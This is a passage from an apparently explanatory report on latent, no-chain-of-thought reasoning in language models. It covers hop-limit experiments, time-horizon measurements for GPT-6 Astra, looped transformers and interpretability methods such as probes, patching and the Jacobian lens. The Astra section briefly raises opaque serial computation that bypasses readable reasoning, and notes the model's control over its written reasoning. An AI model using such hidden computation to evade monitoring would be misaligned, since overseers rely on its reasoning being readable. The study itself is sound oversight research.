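Only one term of the clause can still be true, so x₃ must be true. A total of 0 would mean every term is false, which is a contradiction. Attention heads compute sums of this kind when they compare positions, so one run through the layers can check all the clauses at once. The model then writes one token, which may be a deduced value, a new guess, a marker for backtracking or the final answer. The next run reads the current values back from the text.

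For p variables, the search takes at most p × 2^(p+1) tokens, or about 42 million for 20 variables. But on random formulas near the hardness peak, the model never wrote more than 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables, and every verdict was correct.

The proof shows what a transformer's parameters could do, but not that training would ever produce such parameters, because Pan and colleagues wrote the search as a program and compiled it into them. Each set of parameters also works only up to a fixed number of variables and clauses. To test what training does produce, the researchers trained ordinary models with 70 and 160 million parameters on half a million worked searches. On new formulas with as many variables as the training formulas, these models gave the right verdict more than 99% of the time, even on minimal pairs. In 86% to 99% of cases, every step they wrote was a legal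 DPLL step. Accuracy fell steeply on formulas with more variables, so the models had learned a procedure tied to the sizes they had seen, even though their training text spelled out every step. General-purpose models learn from much less uniform text, and a correct verdict from one of them is no evidence that it runs DPLL.

In the compiled model, seven layers carry out one step of the search. Without the text it writes, the model would get no further than its first deduction or guess.

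### Composing many changes in a few layers

A model may need fewer layers than the number of steps a person would write down. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla sit in seats 1, 2 and 3, and then the people in two of the seats swap places four times: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 2 again, and 2 and 3 again. Following the swaps one at a time takes four dependent steps.

| After swap | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 |
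|---|---|---|---|
| none | Anna | Ben | Carla |
| 1 | Ben | Anna | Carla |
| 2 | Ben | Carla | Anna |
| 3 | Carla | Ben | Anna |
| 4 | Carla | Anna | Ben |

Combining the swaps before applying them is faster. The first two together send whoever is in seat 1 to seat 3 and move the others one seat to the left. The last two do the same. One layer can work out both combinations in parallel, without using the seating order. A second layer combines the results, so that the person in seat 1 ends up in seat 2, the one in seat 2 in seat 3, and the one in seat 3 in seat 1. That gives Carla, Anna, Ben, as before. Eight swaps take three layers, and n swaps take about log₂ n. This method is called an associative scan because the grouping of the swaps doesn't change the result, so (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄) has the same effect as a₁a₂a₃a₄.

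Models can learn to do this. *How Do Language Models Track State* reports experiments on models trained on sequences of 100 rearrangements, mostly using a model with only 12 layers. If a model followed the changes one by one, a linear probe should be able to read the current arrangement at a few more positions with each layer. If it used an associative scan, the number of those positions should roughly double with each layer. The researchers saw the faster growth, and the results of activation patching were consistent with it. Accuracy was near-perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then dropped sharply. The researchers caution that a model using a given algorithm must show these patterns, but that the patterns don't prove the model uses it. They also leave open whether models use the same method when they read ordinary text.

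Some constraint propagation allows the same shortcut. "If Ben is in seat 1, Carla is in seat 2" and "if Carla is in seat 2, Anna is in seat 3" combine into "if Ben is in seat 1, Anna is in seat 3", whether or not Ben is in seat 1. A model can combine many such pairs in parallel, so a chain of n implications needs only about log₂ n rounds. The shortcut fails when a deduction depends on two earlier ones at once, as it can in 3-SAT. The combined rules then have more and more conditions, and nobody knows a general way to shorten such chains. The number of steps in a written solution therefore doesn't reliably show how many layers a model would need without writing.

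### Filler text and repeated questions

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and told them to reply with only a number. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, compared with 90.6% when it could reason in writing first. When Greenblatt placed the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer, the score rose to 51%. Repeating the problem five times had the same effect, and 300 words of Latin placeholder text also worked. On randomly generated arithmetic, ten repeats raised the score from 46% to 60%. Older models such as GPT-4 did not improve on the arithmetic.

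The filler text is fixed in advance, so it cannot carry results from the model's top layer back to the bottom, and therefore cannot have lengthened the chain of dependent steps. It does give the model more positions to compute at in parallel, and later positions can read the results. Greenblatt notes that the benefit might be limited to the arithmetic in the problems. Counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%.

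### Questions that chain facts together

A question such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" has two hops, because the model has to find the age, 86, before it can find the element. Greenblatt used such questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. To guard against shortcuts, each type of question had enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time, and the facts in a question were largely unrelated. With filler text, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. GPT-4 answered about 10% and 4%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

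A comparison with sums suggests that these questions are hard because the steps must be done in order. Claude Opus 4.5 added two recalled numbers, such as the age at which someone died and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, with 85.7% accuracy. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3%. The model can look up the two numbers at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same extra step lowered accuracy from 89% to 36%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but that is unlikely to explain drops this large.

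The number of hops a model can manage varies, however. When Greenblatt put repeated tables of all the necessary facts into the prompt, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Finding a fact in memory probably uses more layers than copying it from the prompt.

### Measuring immediate answers in human time

To compare different kinds of task, researchers often convert accuracy into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. They fit a curve of the form

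ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × ln(t / h),

where p is the success rate, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and a is a negative number that sets how fast success declines on longer tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes for immediate answers in mathematics and found that this figure had been doubling every nine months. The human times were themselves estimates by Opus 4.5 of how long a strong high-school competitor would need.

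In June 2026, the study *Think Fast* extended the method to dozens of task sets, ranging from school mathematics and science questions to code, chess and Sudoku. Most require a single-token answer. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range from 50 seconds to about an hour. According to Rohan Subramani, who has independently tested models' immediate answers, the time horizon for such answers had doubled roughly once a year until then.

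GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was too capable for this suite to measure well. It scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 sets of tasks, while GPT-5.5 had done so on four. The fitted time horizon was 2.5 hours, but that number means little. The value of a was about −0.28, so success would fall from 80% to 50% only as tasks became 150 times longer, and the suite contained too few long tasks to show where the decline ends. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes (range 8 minutes to an hour). One critic objected that Astra might well solve some two-hour tasks, in which case 19 minutes is too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that the model can do much more without written reasoning, and mentions tests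 by the UK AI Security Institute that suggest a roughly tenfold longer time horizon.

A single time horizon hides large differences between tasks, and the grid puzzles in the suite improved much less than the chained lookups.

| Tasks, answered immediately | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Puzzle Baron logic puzzles | 3% | 35% |
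| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a grid puzzle with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |

The Sudoku questions take a single-token answer, so each can cover at most one entry of the grid. Guessing a digit from 1 to 9 would be right 11% of the time. With written reasoning, Astra completed most of the very hard grids in Sudoku-Extreme. The two sets of puzzles aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that solving Sudoku still depends mostly on written steps.

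### Subramani's 24 prompts

Subramani doubted the reported jump and wrote 24 new prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, instructing the models to answer in the first token. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each answered every prompt at least 20 times, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any sample. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

One question asks for the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra answered correctly in all 20 samples and Sol in none. When the question described sake by the flag of its country of origin instead of naming it, Astra was again right every time and Sol was right once. Twenty correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 83%, so the difference between the models isn't luck. But repeated samples of one question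 don't show how many other questions a model could answer.

The sake question is a small constraint problem. Its variables are a grain, three letters and a physicist, and each condition links one of them to the next. A solver can follow this chain from the drink to the name without guessing or backtracking. A correct answer therefore suggests that a model can take several dependent steps before it writes anything, but it isn't evidence that the model can search. The model might also skip part of the chain if the word "physicist" activates a handful of famous names at once, since it would then only have to check which of them fits the letters. Subramani accepts that Astra may skip steps in some questions but thinks this unlikely for most.

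Another group of prompts makes shortcuts less plausible. They start from a city whose airport is named after an inventor and ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Subramani described the city in four ways, each less direct than the one before.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
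| Last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Last national capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

All four versions have the same answer, so a model that merely favoured that element would do equally well on each. Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew longer. Sol's 30% on the shortest version may include some lucky guesses, since most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves few elements to choose from. Both models failed completely on another prompt, which asked them to decode a message from one worked example.

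### Why Astra answers more without writing

Subramani's first explanation for the longer time horizon was contamination. That can't explain the results on the invented questions unless the training data included very similar ones. The model may have trained on other questions of the same type, but that would be practice rather than memorization. Contamination could more easily explain the results on the *Think Fast* tasks, because most of them come from collections that existed before Astra.

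A better-trained model might also store facts more firmly and retrieve them in fewer layers, leaving more layers for the next hop. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, attributes Astra's general strength mainly to better training methods and data. According to Subramani, OpenAI similarly attributed the gain in immediate answers to the model's greater intelligence. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain the gain, because something specific in the model has to make room for the additional lookups.

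One possibility is a looped transformer, in which the vectors for a token pass through some or all of the layers more than once before the model writes anything. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice. Each token goes through 44 layers of computation, but the model stores parameters for only 22.

Loops should help particularly with chained questions. Suppose a model stores facts about airports in its early layers but works out which city the question means only in later ones. By then, an ordinary model has already passed the layers that hold the airport facts, while a looped model can run them again. *DiscoLoop* (2026) tested this idea with invented facts and a small model that ran its layers twice, once for each hop. The loop let the model combine facts in ways it hadn't seen in training, but its accuracy was still far from perfect. More loops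 don't always help. In *RecurTrace* (2026), accuracy with a fixed number of loops peaked at two.

Whether Astra has such a loop is less certain than much of the coverage implied. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) first reported that it does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He presumably meant something close to the measure in Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited their use of the looped design. But Pachocki's statement, which Raschka quotes, doesn't mention loops. In September 2026, Raschka considered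 them very likely but unconfirmed.

OpenAI also stated that architectural changes were not the particular cause of Astra's greater control over what it writes in its reasoning. The company found that this control rose together with the ability to answer immediately, but it did not rule out that architecture contributed to the immediate answers.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) cites a result from the *Think Fast* experiments, in which open models with 1.3 times as many layers had time horizons twice as long. At that rate, doubling the depth would make the time horizon about six times as long, which matches the increase from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to Astra's 19. This is weak evidence that depth explains the increase, because the open models also differed in other ways, repeating a layer probably adds less than a new layer would, and OpenAI hasn't published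 the depth of GPT-5.5. The uncertainty ranges of the two time horizons also overlap.

Astra's immediate answers to Sudoku questions barely improved, although extra depth should help with Sudoku too. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes two small models, HRM and TRM, that were trained for the task and solve Sudoku by repeatedly refining the same internal state. If Astra does reuse its layers, the additional passes may be enough for a few more lookups but too few for a long series of eliminations. Its training may also have included many chained questions and little practice at answering Sudoku without writing. Accuracy scores can't separate these two explanations.

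## How researchers look for the computation inside a model

Researchers can rarely tell from accuracy scores which steps a model took, so they also record its activations while it works and change some of them to see how this affects the answer. The seating puzzle with Anna, Ben and Carla is small enough to show how each method works. Suppose a model reads the rules and clues, then "The person in seat 1 is", and has to continue with a name. The right name is Ben if the clue about Anna reads "not in seat 1", and Anna if it reads "not in seat 3". The experiments on this puzzle described below, including their numbers, are hypothetical.

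### Linear probes

If a model solves the puzzle by constraint propagation, it should at some point register that Carla cannot have seat 1. No clue states this, but it follows from the clue that puts Ben immediately to her left. A linear probe can test whether the activations contain this information. Researchers would run the model on thousands of seating puzzles and record the vector h at one layer and one token position. They would label each puzzle 1 if the clues still allow Carla in seat 1 and 0 if they don't, and then fit a list of weights w and a constant b in the formula

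p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Here w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight, and p is the estimated probability that seat 1 is still open to Carla. Fitting adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for puzzles labelled 1 and close to 0 for the others. If the probe classifies new puzzles well at layer 20 but does no better than guessing at layer 5, the information became readable between those layers.

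The probe can be accurate even if the model never drew the conclusion. For example, if the words "to the left of Carla" appear in every training puzzle labelled 0, the probe can succeed by detecting those words. Researchers therefore need puzzles that rule out seat 1 in other ways, such as "Ben is in seat 1". They also need puzzles that use the same words without ruling out seat 1, such as "Ben is not immediately to the left of Carla".

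Even a sound probe may find information that the model never uses, such as what Barez and colleagues call leftovers from earlier processing. A model that follows the opposite-end rule, which seats Anna as far as possible from the forbidden seat, doesn't use Carla's options. It might still represent them, because tracking left and right helps with other kinds of text, and the probe would be just as accurate as in a model that relies on them. One way to test whether the model uses the information is to shift h along the direction w during a run and see whether the model becomes more likely to name Carla.

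A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or encoded in a form from which no linear formula can extract it. Researchers could use a small neural network as the probe instead, but a flexible enough probe might learn to work out Carla's options from the clues on its own. Its success would then be weak evidence that the model had worked them out.

### Activation patching and causal mediation

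Activation patching tests whether a part of the model affects the answer. It uses logits, the scores a model gives to every token before converting them into probabilities. Let D be the logit of "Ben" minus the logit of "Anna". If D is 3, "Ben" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "Anna". If D is negative, "Anna" is more probable.

Researchers first run the model on the prompt with "not in seat 1" and get, say, D = 3. They then run it on the prompt with "not in seat 3", get D = −2, and store the activations. Finally they run the original prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head at the last position with the stored output from the other run. The later layers continue from there as usual. If D is now 0.5, the recovered share of the difference is

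(0.5 − 3) / (−2 − 3) = 0.5.

So this head alone can produce half the effect of changing the clue. Barez and colleagues warn that this ratio can rise above 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unreliable if the two prompts give nearly the same D.

Statisticians use the term causal mediation for questions about how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate variable. In the example, the total effect of changing the clue is −5 and the indirect effect through the head is −2.5. To measure the direct effect, researchers would change the clue but hold the head at its original output. If D came out at −1, the direct effect would be −4. The direct and indirect effects would then add up to −6.5 instead of −5, because the head and the rest of the model don't act independently, so no single percentage can describe how much of the effect passes through the head.

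Repeating the test at every layer and position shows how the information moves through the model. Before the first layer, replacing the whole vector at the seat number in the clue is the same as changing the clue, so the recovered share is 1. Replacing the vector at the last position at this stage has no effect, because both prompts end in the same word. In later layers, the effect should move from the clue to the last position, and the layers where it moves are a good place to look for the attention heads that carry the information.

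But patching only detects what differs between the two prompts. A head that carries the clue about Ben and Carla would have much the same output in both runs, so replacing it would change little even if the model needed it to solve the puzzle. Finding that head takes another minimal pair, in which one prompt has Carla immediately to the left of Ben.

Patching also does not identify which procedure the model uses. A model that propagates constraints and a model that follows the opposite-end rule both use the number of the seat Anna cannot have, so patching the head that carries this number would give the same result in both. To tell the procedures apart, researchers have to look at what later components do with the number, or use puzzles on which the procedures give different answers.

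Researchers can also put numbers on the necessity and sufficiency of a set of components. They replace outputs with neutral values, such as averages over many puzzles, and measure the accuracy M that remains. Barez and colleagues define

necessity = 1 − M(set replaced) / M(original)

sufficiency = M(everything else replaced) / M(original).

Suppose the model gets 90% of puzzles right and two heads both copy the forbidden seat number to the last position. Replacing either head alone leaves accuracy at 90%, so each has a necessity of 0. If replacing both reduces the model to guessing among three names, accuracy falls to 33% and the necessity of the pair is 1 − 0.33/0.90 = 0.63. The score is below 1 only because some guesses are right. A head that the model needs for reading any sentence would also look necessary, so researchers have to check that the replacement leaves unrelated abilities intact.

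### Attribution graphs

Patching shows that a component matters but not what it represents. An attribution graph is meant to show both, as a diagram of the path from the prompt to the answer. The main obstacle is that a single neuron in an MLP layer often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore build a replacement model by training substitutes for the MLP layers. The substitutes produce nearly the same outputs as the originals but compute them from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a clue that forbids a seat. People or language models then name the features by examining the texts that activate them most strongly.

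To draw the graph for one prompt, researchers run the original model and keep the weights with which each attention head mixed information from the tokens. With those weights fixed, and the rescaling inside the model fixed as well, the influence of one feature on the input of a later one becomes linear. The edge from feature A to feature B has the weight

activation of A × change in B's input per unit of A.

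If A has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to B's input, the edge from A to B has a weight of 0.8. Researchers then remove the weakest edges to make the graph readable.

In the seating puzzle, a feature for "Anna cannot have seat 1" and another for "Carla needs someone on her left" might both lead to "Ben in seat 1". That would be evidence that the model uses constraint propagation. A direct edge from the forbidden seat to "Anna at the opposite end" would be evidence that it uses the opposite-end rule. Each graph describes only one prompt, though, and the model may compute the answer differently when the clue changes.

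The graph also leaves part of the computation unexplained. The features never reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so researchers add the difference back as error nodes, which can affect the answer but have no interpretation. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head attended to the clue about Ben rather than the one about Anna. Choosing which condition to apply next may be the most important step in a constraint problem.

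The replacement model may also reach the same output in a different way from the original, so Barez and colleagues require a separate check of how faithful the substitutes are. One measure, loss recovery, compares prediction errors. If the error is 2.0 in the original model, 6.0 with an MLP layer knocked out and 2.4 with its substitute, the substitute recovers (6.0 − 2.4) / (6.0 − 2.0) = 90% of the layer's contribution. Because loss recovery is an average, it can hide large errors on rare inputs such as logic puzzles. Researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model by suppressing the features the graph highlights.

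### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Another approach translates activations into words. The logit lens takes the vector from a middle layer and skips the remaining layers, applying the step that normally turns the final vector into token scores. In the seating puzzle, it might show "Ben" starting to score higher than the other names two thirds of the way through the model. The method works only if the chosen layer encodes information in the same way as the last one, which is often false, particularly for early layers.

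Researchers at Anthropic published a correction for this in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to a middle-layer vector changes the final vectors at that position and all later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with an entry for every pair of numbers in the two vectors. Let hₗ(t) be the vector after layer l at position t, and z(t′) the final vector at position t′. The Jacobian lens uses

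Jₗ = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂hₗ(t),

taken over 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions in which t′ is not before t. The readout is then

softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, W is the table that turns a final vector into token scores, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Leaving out Jₗ gives the logit lens.

An activation may promote a word in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt, so averaging across many contexts shows which words it tends to make the model say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from its middle layers. It is less useful for finding intermediate steps because it tended to predict the answer directly.

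The Jacobian lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in activation space. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The J-space is the set of combinations that a few of these directions can form.

### What the Jacobian lens showed about multi-step reasoning

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6" instead of "8".

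They repeated such swaps on 50 two-hop questions. The answer changed to fit the new intermediate concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number of legs. If the "ant" direction had worked only because it already contained some "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

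Another experiment compared the lens with more conventional probes. For 90 two-hop questions, the researchers built a direction for each unspoken concept from the average activation over prompts that imply it. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
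|---|---|
| Jacobian lens directions | 60% |
| Part of the probe direction inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe direction | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

Most of what the probe direction captured therefore barely affected the answer unless it also changed the J-space. This is measured evidence that a probe can read information the model barely uses.

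The same information can matter in one task and not in another. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 worked on Spanish passages. The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, so a readout alone could not have revealed that the swap would affect only one of them.

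To test reasoning more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active lens directions at each token position across a band of layers. They left out directions for the ten most likely next words to avoid blocking the answer. With the widest band, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the 50 two-hop questions fell from near perfect to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Performance on analogies, translation, summaries and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on school mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its reasoning, probably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

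The swaps are stronger evidence than the suppression test, because researchers can predict the particular wrong answer each swap should produce, whereas suppression can only show that performance falls. Together they are good evidence that Claude holds intermediate results in a form researchers can partly read with the lens. But the two-hop questions are chains in which each step has one input, and none of the tasks in the suppression test was a logic puzzle, where a step often depends on several conditions at once.

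Arithmetic is somewhat closer to constraint solving. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at later and later layers, and activation patching confirmed that these depths mattered for the answer. But the order of the calculation is fixed in advance, while solving a constraint problem also requires deciding which step to take next.

### Limits of the lens and objections from reviewers

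The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The readout also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. In the seating puzzle, a readout of "Ben", "Carla" and "one" could mean that Ben has seat 1, that Carla can't have seat 1, or that the model has just read a clue containing these words. Constraint propagation consists largely of such negative and partial facts, so the readout may leave out the information a researcher is looking for.

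When the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in a range of questions, the answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger intervention. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens. Either would make the lens less reliable for seat numbers and Sudoku digits.

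The lens's readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack this kind of content or the lens fails to read it. They also can't explain how a concept gets into the J-space. The lens can show intermediate results, but researchers have not yet found the operations that produce them.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited from outside researchers, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long object that the J-space depends on the vocabulary. The tokens "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" each get their own direction, but a model might use a single concept for all of them. The model might also distinguish a dog that acts from a dog that is acted on, which the lens cannot do.

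Butlin and colleagues also object to the idea that the J-space is a shared store from which many parts of the model read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that far more components connect to J-space directions than to ordinary ones, by a factor of about a hundred in some parts of the network. Butlin and colleagues reply that wide influence is partly to be expected, because the lens selects directions for their influence on future words. The directions might affect the model through separate mechanisms and have little else in common. The reviewers still consider the evidence for a special set of representations strong. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on an open model.

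The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache doubt that 25 active directions mean 25 separate ideas, because several words can describe one object. They cite a later analysis that found about six coherent ideas in total, typically one or two per layer. Even the small seating puzzle has more possibilities than that, with nine combinations of person and seat, and an empty 9 × 9 Sudoku grid has 729 combinations of cell and digit. A model could still solve such puzzles, because it can spread information over many token positions and retrieve it by attention, but a researcher who looks at one position can see at most a fragment of the solution.

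### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes a method that translates a model's activations into whole sentences instead of single words. It uses two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the text has to preserve information about the activation.

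For the seating puzzle, the text might read "Ben has to be in seat 1 because Carla needs him on her left", which would express the relations that the Jacobian lens leaves out. However, the texts sometimes contain invented details, and one included a quotation that was not in the prompt. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes a lot of compute because it produces hundreds of tokens for every activation.

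Barez and colleagues report that models trained to describe activations often reconstruct the original prompt and infer an explanation from it. If an activation contains enough of a constraint puzzle's clues, the copy that writes the description could solve the puzzle itself and describe its own solution. Even a correct and detailed description would then reveal nothing about the steps the original model took.

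### Four tests for a proposed interpretation

All these methods suggest hypotheses, and researchers eventually have to test a complete one. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out four conditions, called axioms. The researcher divides the model T into successive parts and writes a program H that people can understand, with the same number of parts. A function αᵢ translates the model's activations after part i into the program's terms, much as a probe does, and a function γᵢ translates those terms back into activations.

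In the seating puzzle, the program might list the clues, remove impossible seats, then pick the only person left for seat 1. After the second part, α₂ would have to read from the activations {2, 3} for Anna, {1, 2} for Ben and {2, 3} for Carla. In the table, T≤ᵢ is the model's parts up to i, T>ᵢ is the parts after i, and x is the prompt.

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(T≤ᵢ(x)) = H≤ᵢ(α₀(x)) |
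| Component equivalence | αᵢ(T≤ᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(T≤ᵢ₋₁(x))) |
| Prefix replaceability | T(x) = T>ᵢ(γᵢ(H≤ᵢ(α₀(x)))) |
| Component replaceability | T(x) = T>ᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(T≤ᵢ₋₁(x))))) |

The equivalence axioms compare internal states. Prefix equivalence requires the program, run from the start, to agree with the model after every part. Component equivalence tests each part separately, with the model's own state as input. The replaceability axioms require the final answer to stay the same when the program's result is put back into the model. For example, γ₂ would write the three sets of seats into the activations, and the model should still answer "Ben".

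Each condition must hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted failure rate. Researchers estimate the actual failure rate by counting failures on test prompts. If they see no failures in 1,000 prompts, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. They also need to test the parts together, because errors can add up. If ten parts each fail on 5% of prompts, at least one part could fail on half of the prompts.

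Comparing an explanation with a model's internal states can show that the explanation is wrong even when it predicts the model's answers. Palumbo and colleagues compared two interpretations of a small model trained on 2-SAT. Both matched the model's answers on more than 98% of formulas, but one disagreed with its internal state on up to 31% of formulas and the other on up to 18%.

The result depends on which internal states count as equal. In a model that adds numbers and keeps the remainder, a known interpretation matched one stage perfectly when the researchers treated states with the same later effects as equal, but never matched when they rounded the values to one decimal place. A researcher can therefore make an interpretation look better by choosing a more generous rule for equality. Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as a minimum that may not always be sufficient.

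### Why constraint problems are hard for these tools

Clues interact, so their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Ben is in seat 1 in a third of the six possible seating orders of Anna, Ben and Carla. That share rises to one half if we know only that Anna is not in seat 1, or only that Ben sits immediately to the left of Carla. With both clues it is 1. The clue about Anna adds one sixth on its own but one half once the other clue is known. A component that carries this clue may therefore look unimportant on one set of puzzles and essential on another, even if it does the same thing in both.

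Several procedures also use the same information. In the seating puzzle, a signal for "Anna, seat 2" could represent an option that propagation hasn't ruled out, a guess that backtracking search will soon undo, or part of an order that the model is checking along with five others. A probe might find the signal in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to track how the signal changes over several layers.

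Backup components can also hide a part's role by taking over when researchers disable it. A puzzle's logic can create backups too, because the same conclusion often follows in more than one way. For example, Ben must have seat 1 because neither Anna nor Carla can. Another way to reach this conclusion is to start from Ben and Carla needing adjacent seats. That leaves Anna an end seat, and the clue rules out seat 1 for her. If a model follows both lines of reasoning in parallel, disabling one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model was using both.

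Disabling several components at once would reveal such backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of heads and about 166 million triples. Researchers can test small, purpose-trained models much more thoroughly, because these have only a few heads and a limited range of possible puzzles.

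## Small models trained on one constraint problem

The most detailed account of how a model solves a constraint problem it was trained for comes from work on Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer on worked Sudoku solutions and studied how it chooses the next digit.

### Training on a solver's steps

The model has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each. Its vocabulary is almost entirely the 729 possible placements, such as "row 5, column 5 is 3", each a single token. A few extra tokens mark events such as the end of the clues or the start or failure of a guess. A solution is a list of placements with occasional markers.

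A conventional solver produced the training text from 2.7 million puzzles. It applies the two elementary rules that are not enough to solve Snowflake Sudoku. It first fills in naked singles, which are cells with only one possible digit left. When none remain, it looks for hidden singles, which are digits with only one possible cell left in some row, column or box. If it finds neither, it starts a backtracking search in a cell with the fewest candidates. It breaks ties at random so the model can't learn a fixed order. Most of this procedure comes from *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025). After training, the model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

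The order of the steps in the training text strongly affects how many puzzles a model solves. Shah and colleagues trained a similar model on 1.9 million Sudokus that require no guessing. It solved 7.2% of puzzles when the training solutions listed the cells from top left to bottom right, and 87% when they listed the cells in the order a solver had filled them. When the solver also supplied the next cell to fill, this second model chose the right digit 99% of the time, so the hard part is finding a cell that can be filled now.

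Kniazev and Fijalkow's model writes down every placement, so each run through its layers only has to find the next one. Their explanation covers this single step.

### Rows, columns and boxes instead of cells

The researchers first trained linear probes to read the digit in each cell from the vector at the end of the clues. Accuracy never exceeded about 80%. They then trained 243 probes, one for every combination of a digit with a row, column or box. For example, one probe tests whether row 5 contains a 4. These probes were essentially perfect from layer 4 onwards. Probes for the digits that each cell can still take were also perfect, but only in the middle layers.

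An example shows why the results differ. Suppose the cell in row 5, column 5 is empty. Row 5 contains 1, 4 and 7, column 5 contains 2, 4 and 9, and the middle box contains 3, 6 and 8. In the table, a 1 means the digit is present.

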